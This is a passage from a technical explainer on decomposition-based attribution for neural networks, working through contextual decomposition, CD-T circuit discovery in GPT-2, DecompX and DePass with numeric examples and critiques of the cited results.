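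Softmax sharing satisfies the conditions on the total and on equal inputs, but it gives nonzero shares to zero inputs and cannot give a negative share of a positive output. The positive-only rule fails only the condition on signs, because it gives $b$ a share of zero. Under the "alone first" rule, the shares add up to the total within a run, but equal inputs get unequal shares. For example, if a tanh receives 1 from each of two streams, its output is 0.964, of which the part of interest gets tanh(1), or 0.762, and the other gets 0.202.

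For a ReLU, the ratio rule and the Shapley average satisfy all four conditions, yet one gives 3 and −2 and the other 2 and −1. (With GELU, the average can occasionally get a sign wrong, because raising the input from −2 to −1 lowers the output from about −0.05 to −0.16.)

The two rules also differ in whether splitting a stream changes its total share. Suppose we split $a$ into two streams of 1.5 each. Under the ratio rule they get 1.5 each, so their total is still 3. Under the Shapley average their total rises from 2 to about 2.17, because there are now more orders to average over. This is a reason to choose the ratio rule if we want to regroup labels freely. But the ratio rule assigns every stream zero when the neuron is off, so the average is more useful for finding which stream kept it off.

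### Normalisation and attention weights

Holding the divisor of a normalisation step fixed is another form of the ratio rule. For layer norm, Modarressi and colleagues subtract each stream's own mean from it, then divide the result by the standard deviation of the full vector.

The "alone first" rule gives a very different result. For example, the vector $(1,4)$ can be split into $a=(2,1)$ and $b=(-1,3)$. Without its learned scale and shift, layer norm turns the whole vector into $(-1,1)$. With a frozen divisor of 1.5, $a$ becomes about $(0.33,-0.33)$ and $b$ about $(-1.33,1.33)$. But layer norm applied to $a$ alone gives $(1,-1)$, which leaves $(-2,2)$ for $b$. If $a$ were a hundred times shorter, layer norm would still stretch it to $(1,-1)$, apart from atiny constant that prevents division by zero. The formula that Kersten and colleagues use therefore gives even a very weak stream the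 length of a full activation.

Freezing an attention weight assigns all the credit for the product of weight and value to the value. Arras and colleagues call this the "signal-take-all" rule. If a weight of 0.75 multiplies a value of 4, the token that supplied the value receives the full credit of 3. The tokens that supplied the query and key receive none, although they determined the weight.

Arras and colleagues compare this with AttnLRP, which gives half the product to each factor. In the example, the value and the weight each receive 1.5, and the weight's share continues backward through the softmax to the query and key. The softmax causes a problem like the sigmoid's, because two scores of zero produce weights of 0.5 each. AttnLRP multiplies each score by the softmax's derivative at those scores, which doesn't preserve the total. If the scores are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12.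 A contribution of 1 assigned to the larger weight becomes only 0.24 at its score, and the remaining 0.76 is not assigned to any input.

Arras and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 28,600 sentences in which a model has to choose a singular or plural verb despite a distracting noun. They counted how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. On GPT-2 small, frozen weights did slightly better than AttnLRP (74% against 71%), but on Llama-3.2-1B they did much worse (69% against 88%). Arras and colleagues could not explain why the order changed between model families. The test assumes that a model which chooses the right verb does so because of the subject.

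### Products of two sums

The weight in an attention head and the gate in a gated MLP are themselves functions of several streams. Suppose a gate receives 2 from $a$ and 1 from $b$, and the signal it multiplies receives 3 from $a$ and −1 from $b$. The output is $3 \times 2 = 6$, which expands into

$$(2+1)(3-1) = \underbrace{6}_{a\text{ with }a} \underbrace{{}-2}_{a\text{ with }b} \underbrace{{}+3}_{b\text{ with }a} \underbrace{{}-1}_{b\text{ with }b}$$

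The −2 and the 3 are the cross terms.

Murdoch and colleagues assign a term to the phrase of interest only if nothing outside the phrase contributed to it. If the phrase is $a$, it gets 6 and the rest gets 0; if the phrase is $b$, it gets −1 and the rest gets 7. The shares of $a$ and $b$ sum to 5 instead of 6 because the cross terms, which total 1, go to the rest in both cases. Under a separate convention for biases, the product of a bias and a contribution from the phrase counts towards the phrase, but a product of two biases goes to the rest.

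If we freeze the gate at 3 instead, $a$ gets $3 \times 3 = 9$ and $b$ gets $3 \times (-1) = -3$. Giving half the product to each factor and applying the ratio rule to each half results in 6.5 for $a$ and −0.5 for $b$. This is the same as dividing every cross term equally between its two streams, and the equality holds for any numbers:

$$\tfrac12 g_a(s_a+s_b) + \tfrac12 s_a(g_a+g_b) = g_a s_a + \tfrac12\,(g_a s_b + g_b s_a)$$

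Here $g$ stands for the parts of the gate and $s$ for the parts of the signal. The Shapley average of the product also gives 6.5 and −0.5, because $a$ adds 6 when it comes first and 7 when it comes last.

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, apply the strict treatment of cross terms to a whole attention head. They compute scores from only the relevant parts of the query and key, take the softmax of these scores, and multiply the resulting weights by the relevant part of the values. They assign the rest of the head's output to the irrelevant part.

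Suppose an attention head puts a weight of 0.9 on one of ten positions, and the relevant part has a nonzero value at that position but contributes nothing to any attention score. The softmax of the relevant part's ten zero scores is 0.1 at every position, so the relevant part gets 0.1 times its value. With frozen attention weights, it would get 0.9 times the same value. Under both methods, the parts add up exactly to the head's output.

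### Biases

Most layers outside recent Llama-style models add a bias before the activation function. If the bias isn't counted as one of the parts, the shares given by the ratio rule no longer sum to the output. With a bias of 2, the example neuron has an input and output of 3, but the shares of $a$ and $b$ still sum to 1. The simplest remedy is to treat biases as a separate part, as *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* does. Otherwise, the bias has to be divided among the other parts.

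Hsu and colleagues divide it by relative magnitude, a rule they credit to Singh and colleagues:

$$\text{bias share of } a = \frac{|Wa|}{|Wa|+|Wb|}\;\text{bias}$$

For the neuron, $a$ gets 3/5 of the bias and $b$ gets 2/5. The parts become 4.2 and −1.2, which sum to 3. Hsu and colleagues say this split is meant to keep the bias from changing the relative magnitudes of the two parts. It works when the parts have the same sign, but here they have opposite signs, and the ratio of their sizes changes from 1.5 to 3.5.

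DecompX uses a rule called AbsDot, which divides the bias vector among the streams in proportion to the absolute value of each stream's dot product with the bias. AbsDot agrees with the relative magnitude rule on single numbers but can differ from it on vectors, because AbsDot gives each stream one weight for the whole vector, while relative magnitude, applied coordinate by coordinate, gives each stream a separate weight for each coordinate.

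For example, let the streams be $(3,1)$ and $(2,-4)$ and the bias $(1,2)$. Relative magnitude gives the first stream $(0.6,0.4)$ of the bias and the second $(0.4,1.6)$. The streams' dot products with the bias are 5 and −6, so AbsDot gives the first stream 5/11 of the bias, about $(0.45,0.91)$, and the second 6/11, about $(0.55,1.09)$.

Modarressi and colleagues reason that a bias should mostly affect streams that are long and aligned with it. Cosine similarity alone ignores length, so it could give part of the bias to a padding token whose vector is close to zero. But AbsDot uses absolute values, so in this example it gives the larger share to the stream that points against the bias. They present AbsDot as a reasonable choice supported by preliminary results and acknowledge that other rules are possible.

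### Why adding up does not settle the choice

Any weights that sum to one will divide a neuron's output completely, so exact recomposition is easy to achieve. Saphra and Lopez found that the two parts of their contextual decomposition reproduced the logits with an average relative error below $10^{-5}$. They note that this figure does not include errors in how the method divides credit between the words of interest and their interactions with other words. Since they wanted to measure those interactions, the low error did not establish that their measurement was accurate.

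Hong and colleagues used a deletion test to compare rules, running Llama-2-7B on short factual prompts. They included two alternatives to the softmax. Linear-norm subtracts the smallest part from every part, then divides each result by the sum of the results. In the neuron example, it gives shares of 1 and 0, but an added stream with an input of zero would get 2/7 of the output. Linear-weighted divides the activation linearly among the parts and appears to be the ratio rule.

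Removing the top-scoring 10% of tokens changed the probability of the correct answer by 81% with softmax sharing, 65% with linear-norm and 59% with linear-weighted. When Hong and colleagues kept only the top-scoring half of the tokens, the probability changed by 82%, 88% and 92% respectively, where a smaller change is better. Linear-weighted, the only one of the three rules that gives nothing to a zero input, came last on both measures. Perhaps large shares of opposite sign make the token ranking less stable over many layers, but the comparison doesn't test this. Hong and colleagues say that the softmax rule has a "heuristic origin". The deletion test uses only the order of the tokens' scores, so it cannot show whether $a$'s share of the neuron should be 0.993, 2 or 3.

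## Two-part decomposition: relevant and irrelevant

Contextual decomposition (CD) uses just two component streams. An analyst picks some words of interest, and the method writes every activation as

$$h = \beta + \gamma$$

where $\beta$ is the part that comes from those words alone. Everything else goes into $\gamma$, including whatever the words of interest produced jointly with other words. At the last layer, multiplying $\beta$ by the output weights gives the phrase's score for each class or next token. Scoring a different phrase takes a new run.

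### Gate by gate through an LSTM

The LSTMs for which Murdoch and colleagues built the method keep two vectors: a cell state $c_t$, which serves as memory, and a hidden state $h_t$. At each word $x_t$, the network computes a forget gate $f_t$, an input gate $i_t$ and an output gate $o_t$, all with values between 0 and 1, and a candidate update $g_t$ with values between −1 and 1. Each gate has the form $\sigma(Wx_t + Vh_{t-1} + b)$ with its own weights, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and the update has the same form with a tanh. The network then computes

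$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

CD first splits the forget gate, the input gate and the update. The input to each is a sum of terms from the current word, the $\beta$ and $\gamma$ parts of the previous hidden state, and a bias. The Shapley average turns the sigmoid or tanh of this sum into a sum of shares, one for each term. Murdoch and colleagues call this step linearising, although each share is still a nonlinear function of the inputs.

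The forget gate then multiplies the old cell state. Suppose the phrase contributes 2 to one coordinate of the cell, and the gate's value of 0.9 consists of 0.6 from the bias, 0.1 from the phrase and 0.2 from other words. The network keeps $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ of the phrase's content. CD leaves $0.7 \times 2 = 1.4$ in $\beta$ and moves the other 0.4 to $\gamma$, because 0.2 of the gate's value comes from other words. CD repeats this split at every later word, so after ten words with the same gate values, $\beta$ would hold 0.06 of the original 2, while the network would still hold 0.70.

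CD splits the product of input gate and update in the same strict way, then adds the results to obtain the two parts of the new cell state. For the hidden state, it splits $\tanh(c_t)$ between these parts and multiplies both by the whole output gate. Other words can therefore scale $\beta$ up or down at this step, so $\beta$ does not literally come from the phrase alone. Murdoch and colleagues found that splitting the output gate too didn't improve their results.

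They tested the method on an LSTM that classified movie reviews as positive or negative with 87.2% accuracy. They looked for reviews in which a phrase one to two thirds the length of the review had the opposite sentiment to the whole, then compared the scores of the positive and negative phrases. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which runs from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation), was 0.74 for CD, 0.61 for gradients and 0.58 for leaving words out one at a time. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a neutral input, reached only 0.33 and gave 87% of the positive phrases a negative score.

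The sentiment labels came from human annotators, so the test shows that $\beta$ agrees with how people judge a phrase. It is evidence about the network only to the extent that the network treats the phrase similarly.

### Convolutional networks

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, extended CD to image classifiers. Their first version used the LSTM rules and did poorly on deep networks trained on ImageNet. They then split each bias between the relevant and irrelevant parts in proportion to their magnitudes, and switched to the "alone first" rule for ReLUs, which replaces $\beta$ with $\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$.

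Image networks also have max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values. CD finds the position with the largest total and takes both parts from there. If two neighbours have $\beta$ values of 4 and 1 and $\gamma$ values of −3 and 2, the totals are 1 and 3. CD therefore takes $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$ from the second position, even though the first has the larger $\beta$.

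The ReLU rule can assign $\beta$ activity that never occurred. If a neuron receives 3 from the patch of interest and −5 from the rest of the image, the rule sets $\beta$ to 3 and $\gamma$ to −3, even though the neuron stays off. The two cancel in the sum, but the next layer's rules process them separately.

Singh and colleagues also used the scores to build a hierarchy. Their algorithm starts from single words or image patches and repeatedly adds the neighbours that change a group's score most. Eleven graduate students then used such explanations to try to tell which of two models was more accurate. On ImageNet, they did better than chance with only one of the four methods tested, the hierarchy, but its lead over the others was not statistically significant.

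### Choosing which interactions count

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, argue that assigning every interaction with other words to $\gamma$ gives it too much. In "The boys near the car greet", the form of the verb depends on "boys", but when to use that information depends on the words in between. They therefore assign the phrase's content to $\beta$ even when other words contribute to the gate that multiplies it, but leave other words' content that the phrase gates in $\gamma$. In the forget-gate example, $\beta$ now keeps the full 1.8, as if we had frozen the gate.

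They applied this version to a two-layer LSTM language model and measured the percentage of sentences in which the correct verb form scored higher than the wrong one. The table compares the full model's percentages with those obtained using scores from selected parts of the decomposition. The second noun in each sentence, such as "car", is a distractor.

| Subject / distractor | Full model | Subject only | Biases only | Subject, no bias interactions | Same, bias first in every order |
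|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular / singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| Singular / plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 | 14.3 |
| Plural / singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 | 82.7 |
| Plural / plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 | 81.0 |

The biases alone nearly always favour the singular, so the model seems to predict a singular verb by default and a plural one only when information from the subject favours it. The plural forms of these verbs were over five times as common in the training text, so frequency doesn't explain this default.

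The last two columns differ only in the allocation rule. Murdoch and colleagues put the bias first in every order of the Shapley average, whereas Jumelet and colleagues average over all orders. This changes one accuracy from 72.7% to 14.8%, even though the parts add up to the same logits under both rules. Jumelet and colleagues noticed the effect only after peer review and report that their main conclusions hold under both rules. They also describe the link between plural subjects and plural verbs as causal, but their accuracies measure the subject's contribution in an ordinary run, with nothing removed from the input.

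### The phrase's score still depends on its context

*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) shows that $\beta$ depends on the context as well as the phrase, so the same phrase can get different scores in different sentences. In the LSTM version, the Shapley average includes the term $\sigma(\beta+\gamma)-\sigma(\gamma)$, which changes with $\gamma$. In the version for image networks, the context affects $\beta$ through the bias. In the earlier example with inputs of 3 and −2 and a bias of 2, a phrase that supplied the 3 would have a $\beta$ of 4.2. If the context contributed −7 instead of −2, the phrase would get less of the bias and $\beta$ would be 3.6.

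To measure the interaction between "not" and "interesting", one subtracts their separate scores from the score of "not interesting". If the score of "interesting" already reflects the "not" beside it, the difference does not isolate the interaction.

Jin and colleagues' remedy is to average over many contexts. They use a language model to generate 20 alternatives for the words around the phrase, within a window of ten, and define the new share at each nonlinear step as

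$$\beta' = \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[\,\sigma(\beta+\gamma) - \sigma(\gamma)\,\big]$$

This is called sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD). A second method, sampling and occlusion (SOC), replaces the phrase with padding in each sampled context and averages the change in the output. Its score is therefore an average causal effect, computed without decomposing activations.

On BERT, the correlation between phrase scores and human sentiment ratings rose from 0.31 with CD to 0.60 with SCD and 0.66 with SOC. On an LSTM the improvement was smaller, from 0.47 with CD to 0.57 with SCD and 0.56 with SOC. Running the LSTM on the phrase by itself did equally well (0.56), without decomposition or sampling. The ratings are for phrases, not for their roles in particular sentences, so this comparison probably favours scores that ignore context.

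The original $\beta$ is the phrase's share of one activation in one run, so it can reasonably depend on the other words. By averaging, SCD instead estimates what the phrase usually contributes. This is better for studying interactions, but it no longer explains the individual prediction.

### CD-T: splitting an attention head

Hsu and colleagues adapted the method to transformers under the name CD-T. At each attention head, the input is already split into $\beta$ and $\gamma$. They multiply both parts by the query, key and value matrices and split any biases between the parts according to the parts' relative magnitudes. This gives $\beta_q$ and $\gamma_q$ for the query, $\beta_k$ and $\gamma_k$ for the key, and $\beta_v$ and $\gamma_v$ for the value.

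The relevant part of an attention score uses only the relevant query and the relevant key:

$$\beta_{\text{score}} = \frac{\beta_k^{\top}\beta_q}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \gamma_{\text{score}} = \frac{(\beta_k+\gamma_k)^{\top}(\beta_q+\gamma_q)}{\sqrt{d_k}} - \beta_{\text{score}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vector. Both cross terms, $\beta_k^{\top}\gamma_q$ and $\gamma_k^{\top}\beta_q$, go to $\gamma$. CD-T then takes the softmax of the relevant scores alone:

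$$\beta_{\text{weight}} = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta_{\text{score}}), \qquad \gamma_{\text{weight}} = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta_{\text{score}}+\gamma_{\text{score}}) - \beta_{\text{weight}}$$

In models that process text left to right, a mask excludes later positions from both softmaxes. Kersten and colleagues had used the same softmax rule in 2021 for their recurrent model. Finally, CD-T multiplies weights by values and sums over positions:

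$$\beta_z = \beta_{\text{weight}}\,\beta_v, \qquad \gamma_z = (\beta_{\text{weight}}+\gamma_{\text{weight}})(\beta_v+\gamma_v) - \beta_z$$

The output matrix is another linear step.

Suppose $\beta$ makes up half of the query and half of the key at the first of two positions, and the full scores are 4 and 0. The softmax of the full scores gives weights of 0.98 and 0.02. The relevant score at the first position is a quarter of the full score, so the relevant scores are 1 and 0, and their softmax gives 0.73 and 0.27. The relevant weights are flatter than the full weights because most of the first position's score is assigned to $\gamma$.

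The difference grows with more positions and layers. In the earlier example of a head that attends mostly to one of ten positions, CD-T passes on 0.1 of the relevant value, while frozen weights pass on 0.9. Over three such heads in successive layers, frozen weights pass on $0.9^3$, or 73%, of the relevant content, and CD-T only 0.1%. The residual stream carries $\beta$ past each head at full strength, so CD-T preserves direct routes to the output but almost eliminates routes through several heads.

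CD-T can also pass on too much of the relevant value. If a head gives a position a weight of only 0.001, CD-T still passes on a tenth of the relevant value there, which is a hundred times too much. If a component affects only where a later head attends, and not what it copies, $\beta_v$ is zero, so CD-T gives the component no share of that head's output.

### "No approximations"

Hsu and colleagues describe their equations as having "no approximations", in contrast to attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation. This is true of the sum, because CD-T defines each $\gamma$ as the full value minus $\beta$, so the parts add up to the real activation whatever formula is used for $\beta$. But the division between $\beta$ and $\gamma$ is still approximate, and Saphra and Lopez call the LSTM version "only an approximation".

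CD-T's implementation also departs from its equations, which can become numerically unstable after many steps, especially where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have opposite signs. Hsu and colleagues then set one of the two to zero and the other to the sum of both. If they keep $\beta$, a coordinate with $\beta = 3$ and $\gamma = -2$ becomes $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, which preserves the total but reduces $\beta$ by two thirds.

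### Searching for a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that can perform a task while everything else is ablated. To search for one, Hsu and colleagues start $\beta$ at an attention head instead of at a word. If a head $s$ has output $a(s)$ on the current prompt and an average output $\mu(s)$ on a set of reference prompts, they set

$$\beta_s = a(s) - \mu(s), \qquad \gamma_s = \mu(s)$$

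so that $\beta$ is whatever distinguishes this prompt from the reference prompts. The search then goes backward through the model:

1. Carry $\beta$ from each head to the output, and score the head by the task's own measure, computed from $\beta$ alone.
2. Add the highest-scoring heads to the circuit and make them the new targets.
3. Carry $\beta$ from each earlier head to these targets, score it by the relevance ratio, and repeat from step 2.
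4. After each round, remove any head without which the circuit performs better. Stop when the circuit comes close to the full model or no longer improves.

The relevance ratio of a source $s$ to a set of targets $T$ is

$$R(s,T) = \sum_{t \in T} \frac{\lVert \beta_t \rVert_1}{\lVert \gamma_t \rVert_1}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. One decomposition costs about as much as one ordinary run of the model. The pruning step runs the circuit with all other heads ablated, so CD-T proposes the candidates and measured causal effects determine which of them stay.

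### Indirect object identification and two other tasks

In indirect object identification (IOI), a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with the name that occurs only once. The measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, gets about 99% of these prompts right.

Wang and colleagues had manually identified a circuit of 26 heads for this task. At the second "John", duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that the name has appeared before. The induction heads rely on previous token heads, which act at the word after the first "John". At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition (subject-inhibition) heads suppress the repeated name, and name mover heads copy the other name to the output. Negative name movers work against the correct answer, and backup name movers can take over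 if the main ones are ablated.

Hsu and colleagues used prompts with three unrelated names as their reference. In the first round of CD-T, they found three name movers, two negative name movers and three backups. In later rounds, they found three S-inhibition heads, three induction heads and a duplicate token head. One expected induction head (number 9 in layer 6) was missing, and another head appeared in its place. In this walkthrough, they used Wang and colleagues' analysis to decide which positions to examine, so their agreement with that analysis is not fully independent.

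CD-T's success in finding the S-inhibition heads is surprising. If these heads work by steering the name movers' attention away from "John", CD-T's equations do not count that effect. A head at the last position cannot change the value stored at "Mary", so its $\beta$ can reach a name mover's output only through the value at the last position. The ratio can evidently identify an important head through a minor route.

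The greater-than task uses sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. The measure is the total probability of the valid years minus that of the others. It was 0.817 for GPT-2 small, 0.768 for the heads in a manually found circuit and 0.761 for the CD-T circuit. (The published value with all heads ablated, −2.095, must be a mistake, because a difference between two probabilities cannot be below −1.)

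In the docstring task, a four-layer model without MLPs predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The CD-T circuit has nine distinct heads. Five of them are in the eight-head manual circuit, and three more are in an enlarged version of it. Hsu and colleagues tested the circuits only on prompts that the full model answers correctly. The CD-T circuit was right on 57% of them, compared with 54% for the manual circuit and 66% for the enlarged one.

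Across the three tasks, CD-T reached an average ROC AUC of 97%, which is roughly the chance that a random head from the manual circuit scores higher than a random head outside it. Hsu and colleagues call the manual circuits an imperfect standard. CD-T's search took seconds, while ACDC, an earlier method that tests connections by patching activations one at a time, often took hours and was no more accurate. Edge attribution patching, which replaces those tests with gradient estimates, was about as fast as CD-T but slightly less accurate on IOI and greater-than.

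They therefore also measured faithfulness. Ablating all heads lowers the model's performance, and faithfulness is the fraction of that loss that a circuit recovers. On every task, CD-T circuits reached a faithfulness of 1 with fewer heads than circuits found by edge attribution patching, but manually found circuits of the same size did better than both.

The paper's abstract overstates the result when it describes CD-T circuits as "80% more faithful than random circuits". In the test, the CD-T circuit was more faithful than at least 80% of the random circuits, which contained up to about 60% of the model's components (80% for the docstring task). The CD-T circuit for IOI contained only 0.4% of the components, counting each head at each position separately. This is good evidence that CD-T selects useful heads. But selecting heads only requires ranking them well, so the result doesn't show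 that the sizes of the $\beta$ parts are right.

Hsu and colleagues searched only for attention heads and left every MLP in place, although the method could in principle include MLPs. The relevance ratio ignores signs, so it cannot distinguish a head that supports a target from one that opposes it. Ignoring signs did help the researchers find the negative name movers.

The number of heads to add in each round of the search also has to suit the task, because the distribution of scores varies widely, and Hsu and colleagues have not found a setting that works everywhere. They divide each score by the average for its layer, since sources in different layers produce scores of different sizes. The scale of the scores still varied substantially between rounds of the IOI analysis, and they do not identify the cause.

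## Carrying many component streams forward through a transformer

Contextual decomposition follows one phrase at a time, so scoring every token in a prompt takes a separate run for each. DecompX and DePass instead score all tokens together by carrying one stream per token through the network. At each layer, an ordinary transformer run produces an $N \times D$ table of numbers, for $N$ tokens with activations of length $D$. With $M$ streams, the table becomes an $N \times M \times D$ array, or tensor. The entry for token $i$ and stream $m$ is a vector of length $D$, and adding these vectors over all streams gives token $i$'s ordinary activation.

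### DecompX

Modarressi and colleagues built DecompX for BERT and RoBERTa, which process a whole text at once and then classify it. Each input token has its own stream, so $M = N$. In every layer, the method freezes the attention weights and uses them to combine each stream across all positions, separately from the other streams. It divides the biases among the streams with the AbsDot rule, holds the divisors of both normalisation steps fixed, and uses the ratio rule for the MLP.

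Unlike GlobEnc and ALTI, DecompX then continues through the classification head, a small two-layer network that turns the final activation of a special first token into a score for each class. Each token gets a positive or negative share of each class's score, and the shares add up to that score.

Modarressi and colleagues tested the method on sentiment (SST-2), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), question answering (QNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain). They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with a mask token and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The table gives the average fall for BERT over all masking rates; a larger fall is better. Three rows show versions of DecompX with one part removed.

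| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| DecompX without MLPs | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX without classification head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |
| GlobEnc with MLPs added | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
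| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |

The full method beat every competing method on all four tasks. Keeping only the top-scoring 10% of tokens on SST-2 reduced accuracy by 2.64% from 92.89%, compared with drops of 7.34% for the best of the other vector-based methods and 15.6% for the best gradient method.

Leaving out the biases made almost no difference, and on three tasks the result was slightly better without them. Without the biases, the shares no longer add up to the class score, so an inexact sum did about as well in this test as an exact one. Modarressi and colleagues keep the biases because they make the scores easier to interpret. In one example, separator tokens received disproportionately large scores without them.

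The classification head made the largest difference on every task, but leaving it out also changed how tokens were ranked. Without the head there are no class scores, so the researchers ranked tokens by the length of their vectors, which is never negative. A word that counts against the predicted class can then rank as high as one that supports it, and masking that word may raise the class's probability.

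When DecompX leaves out the classification head and GlobEnc includes the MLPs, the main difference between them is that DecompX carries vectors from layer to layer, whereas GlobEnc multiplies tables of lengths. Carrying vectors gave better results on three tasks, by 0.03 to 0.06, but a worse one on SST-2, the sentiment task (0.288 against 0.326). On sentiment, at least, DecompX's lead therefore seems to come from the signed class scores. Those scores still require vectors, because a table of lengths cannot pass through a classification head.

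Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, used DecompX to check a training method. They trained sentiment classifiers with an extra loss that pushes top-layer attention towards words that people consider relevant. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with those words, top-layer attention rose from 35.6 to 78.6. DecompX's scores barely changed (58.5 to 58.4), and ALTI's rose only from 59.0 to 64.5. They concluded that the models had satisfied the extra loss in the top layer without relying much more on the relevant words. They used DecompX only for analysis and chose methods that need less memory and time for training.

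### The steps of DePass

Hong and colleagues presented DePass at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It works on models that predict the next token. Its streams can represent tokens, attention heads, neurons or subspaces, and the split can start at any layer.

The vector $h_{i,m}$ is stream $m$ at token $i$. When the streams stand for input tokens, $h_{i,i}$ starts as token $i$'s embedding, and every other stream at that position starts at zero.

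Before attention, DePass divides every stream by the root mean square of the whole activation $h_i$ and applies the learned scale $\gamma$, entry by entry:

$$\tilde h_{i,m} = \gamma \odot \frac{h_{i,m}}{\mathrm{RMS}(h_i)}$$

The attention step moves each stream between positions with the frozen weights and adds the result to what was already there:

$$h'_{i,m} = h_{i,m} + \sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, \tilde h_{j,m}$$

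The published equation omits the sum over positions and the normalisation, but the streams would not add up without them.

In the MLP, neuron $k$ has an activation $n_{i,k}$, which DePass takes from the ordinary run, and an output vector $v_k$. DePass multiplies each stream by the neuron's input weights $f_k$, and softmax sharing turns the results $f_k \cdot h'_{i,m}$ into each stream's fraction $s_{i,m,k}$ of the neuron's output:

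$$h^{\text{next}}_{i,m} = h'_{i,m} + \sum_k s_{i,m,k}\, n_{i,k}\, v_k$$

These steps describe an MLP with one input matrix. Llama models use gated MLPs, which have two. The streams add up whichever of the two supplies $f_k$, but each stream's share depends on that choice.

After the last layer, a stream's share of a candidate token's logit is the dot product of the stream with that token's row of the unembedding matrix. The shares add up to the logit as long as the final normalisation also divides every stream by the same number.

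### A three-token prompt through one layer

Suppose each activation vector has two entries and the embeddings of three tokens are $(2,2)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(3,-3)$. Their root mean squares are 2, 1 and 3, so with $\gamma = 1$ the normalised vectors are $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The layer has one attention head, whose value and output matrices together multiply a vector by 8. At position 3, the head puts weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on positions 1, 2 and 3.

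Stream 1 at position 3 starts at zero and receives $0.5 \times 8 \times (1,1) = (4,4)$. Stream 2 receives $(-2,2)$. Stream 3 receives $(2,-2)$, which is added to its own embedding to give $(5,-5)$. The three streams sum to $(7,1)$, and dividing by the root mean square of this vector, 5, gives the MLP's input, $(1.4, 0.2)$.

The MLP has a single ReLU neuron that takes half of the first coordinate as its input. It outputs 0.7 and its output vector is $(0,10)$, so it adds $(0,7)$ to the residual stream. DePass computes the shares from the streams before normalisation. Halving their first coordinates gives 2, −1 and 2.5, and the softmax of these numbers is 0.371, 0.018 and 0.611. The streams receive 2.59, 0.13 and 4.28 of the 7.

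If this is the last layer, the final normalisation divides everything by 7.52, and a candidate next token with the unembedding vector $(1,1)$ has a logit of 2.00.

| At position 3 | Stream 1 | Stream 2 | Stream 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, −3) | (3, −3) |
| After attention | (4, 4) | (−2, 2) | (5, −5) | (7, 1) |
| Normalised for the MLP | (0.8, 0.8) | (−0.4, 0.4) | (1, −1) | (1.4, 0.2) |
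| After the MLP | (4, 6.59) | (−2, 2.13) | (5, −0.72) | (7, 8) |
| Share of the logit | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.00 |

The ratio rule would instead split the neuron's 7 among the streams as 4, −2 and 5. Their shares of the logit would then be 1.60, −0.27 and 0.67, which again add up to 2.00. Token 2, which is neutral under the other rule, would count against the prediction.

The same steps repeat in each later layer. After this layer, position 2 holds separate vectors for tokens 1 and 2. If a head in the next layer attends from position 3 to position 2, it moves both vectors to position 3, and each joins the stream there with its own label.

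### Token scores and deletion

For the prompt "The capital of France is", Hong and colleagues report that "capital" contributes 8.94 to the logit of "Paris" and "France" contributes 5.06. The words "The", "of" and "is" each contribute between 1.02 and 1.20, and the start-of-text token contributes −0.30, bringing the total to 17.12. The continuation "known" has a logit of 12.62, with 6.00 from "capital" and 1.80 from "France".

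Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and because the readout is linear, we can subtract each word's share of one logit from its share of another. "France" adds 3.26 more to the logit for "Paris" than to the logit for "known", and "capital" adds 2.94 more. So although "capital" has the largest share of both logits, "France" contributes slightly more to the difference between them.

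The similar positive scores of the three function words may partly come from softmax sharing.

In their main deletion test, Hong and colleagues compared DePass with three gradient methods and three attention methods, using Llama-2-13b-chat on indirect object identification and on Known_1000, a set of factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by". On both tasks, removing the tokens that DePass ranked highest changed the probability of the correct answer more than removing those chosen by any other method. When they kept only the highest-ranked tokens, all the methods did about equally well, with the attention methods slightly ahead. They report similar advantages for DePass on smaller Llama and Qwen models.

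Low-scoring tokens can still matter to the answer. With Llama-2-7B on Known_1000, removing the lowest-scoring 10% of tokens changed the answer's probability by 43.5% on average.

### Finding misleading words

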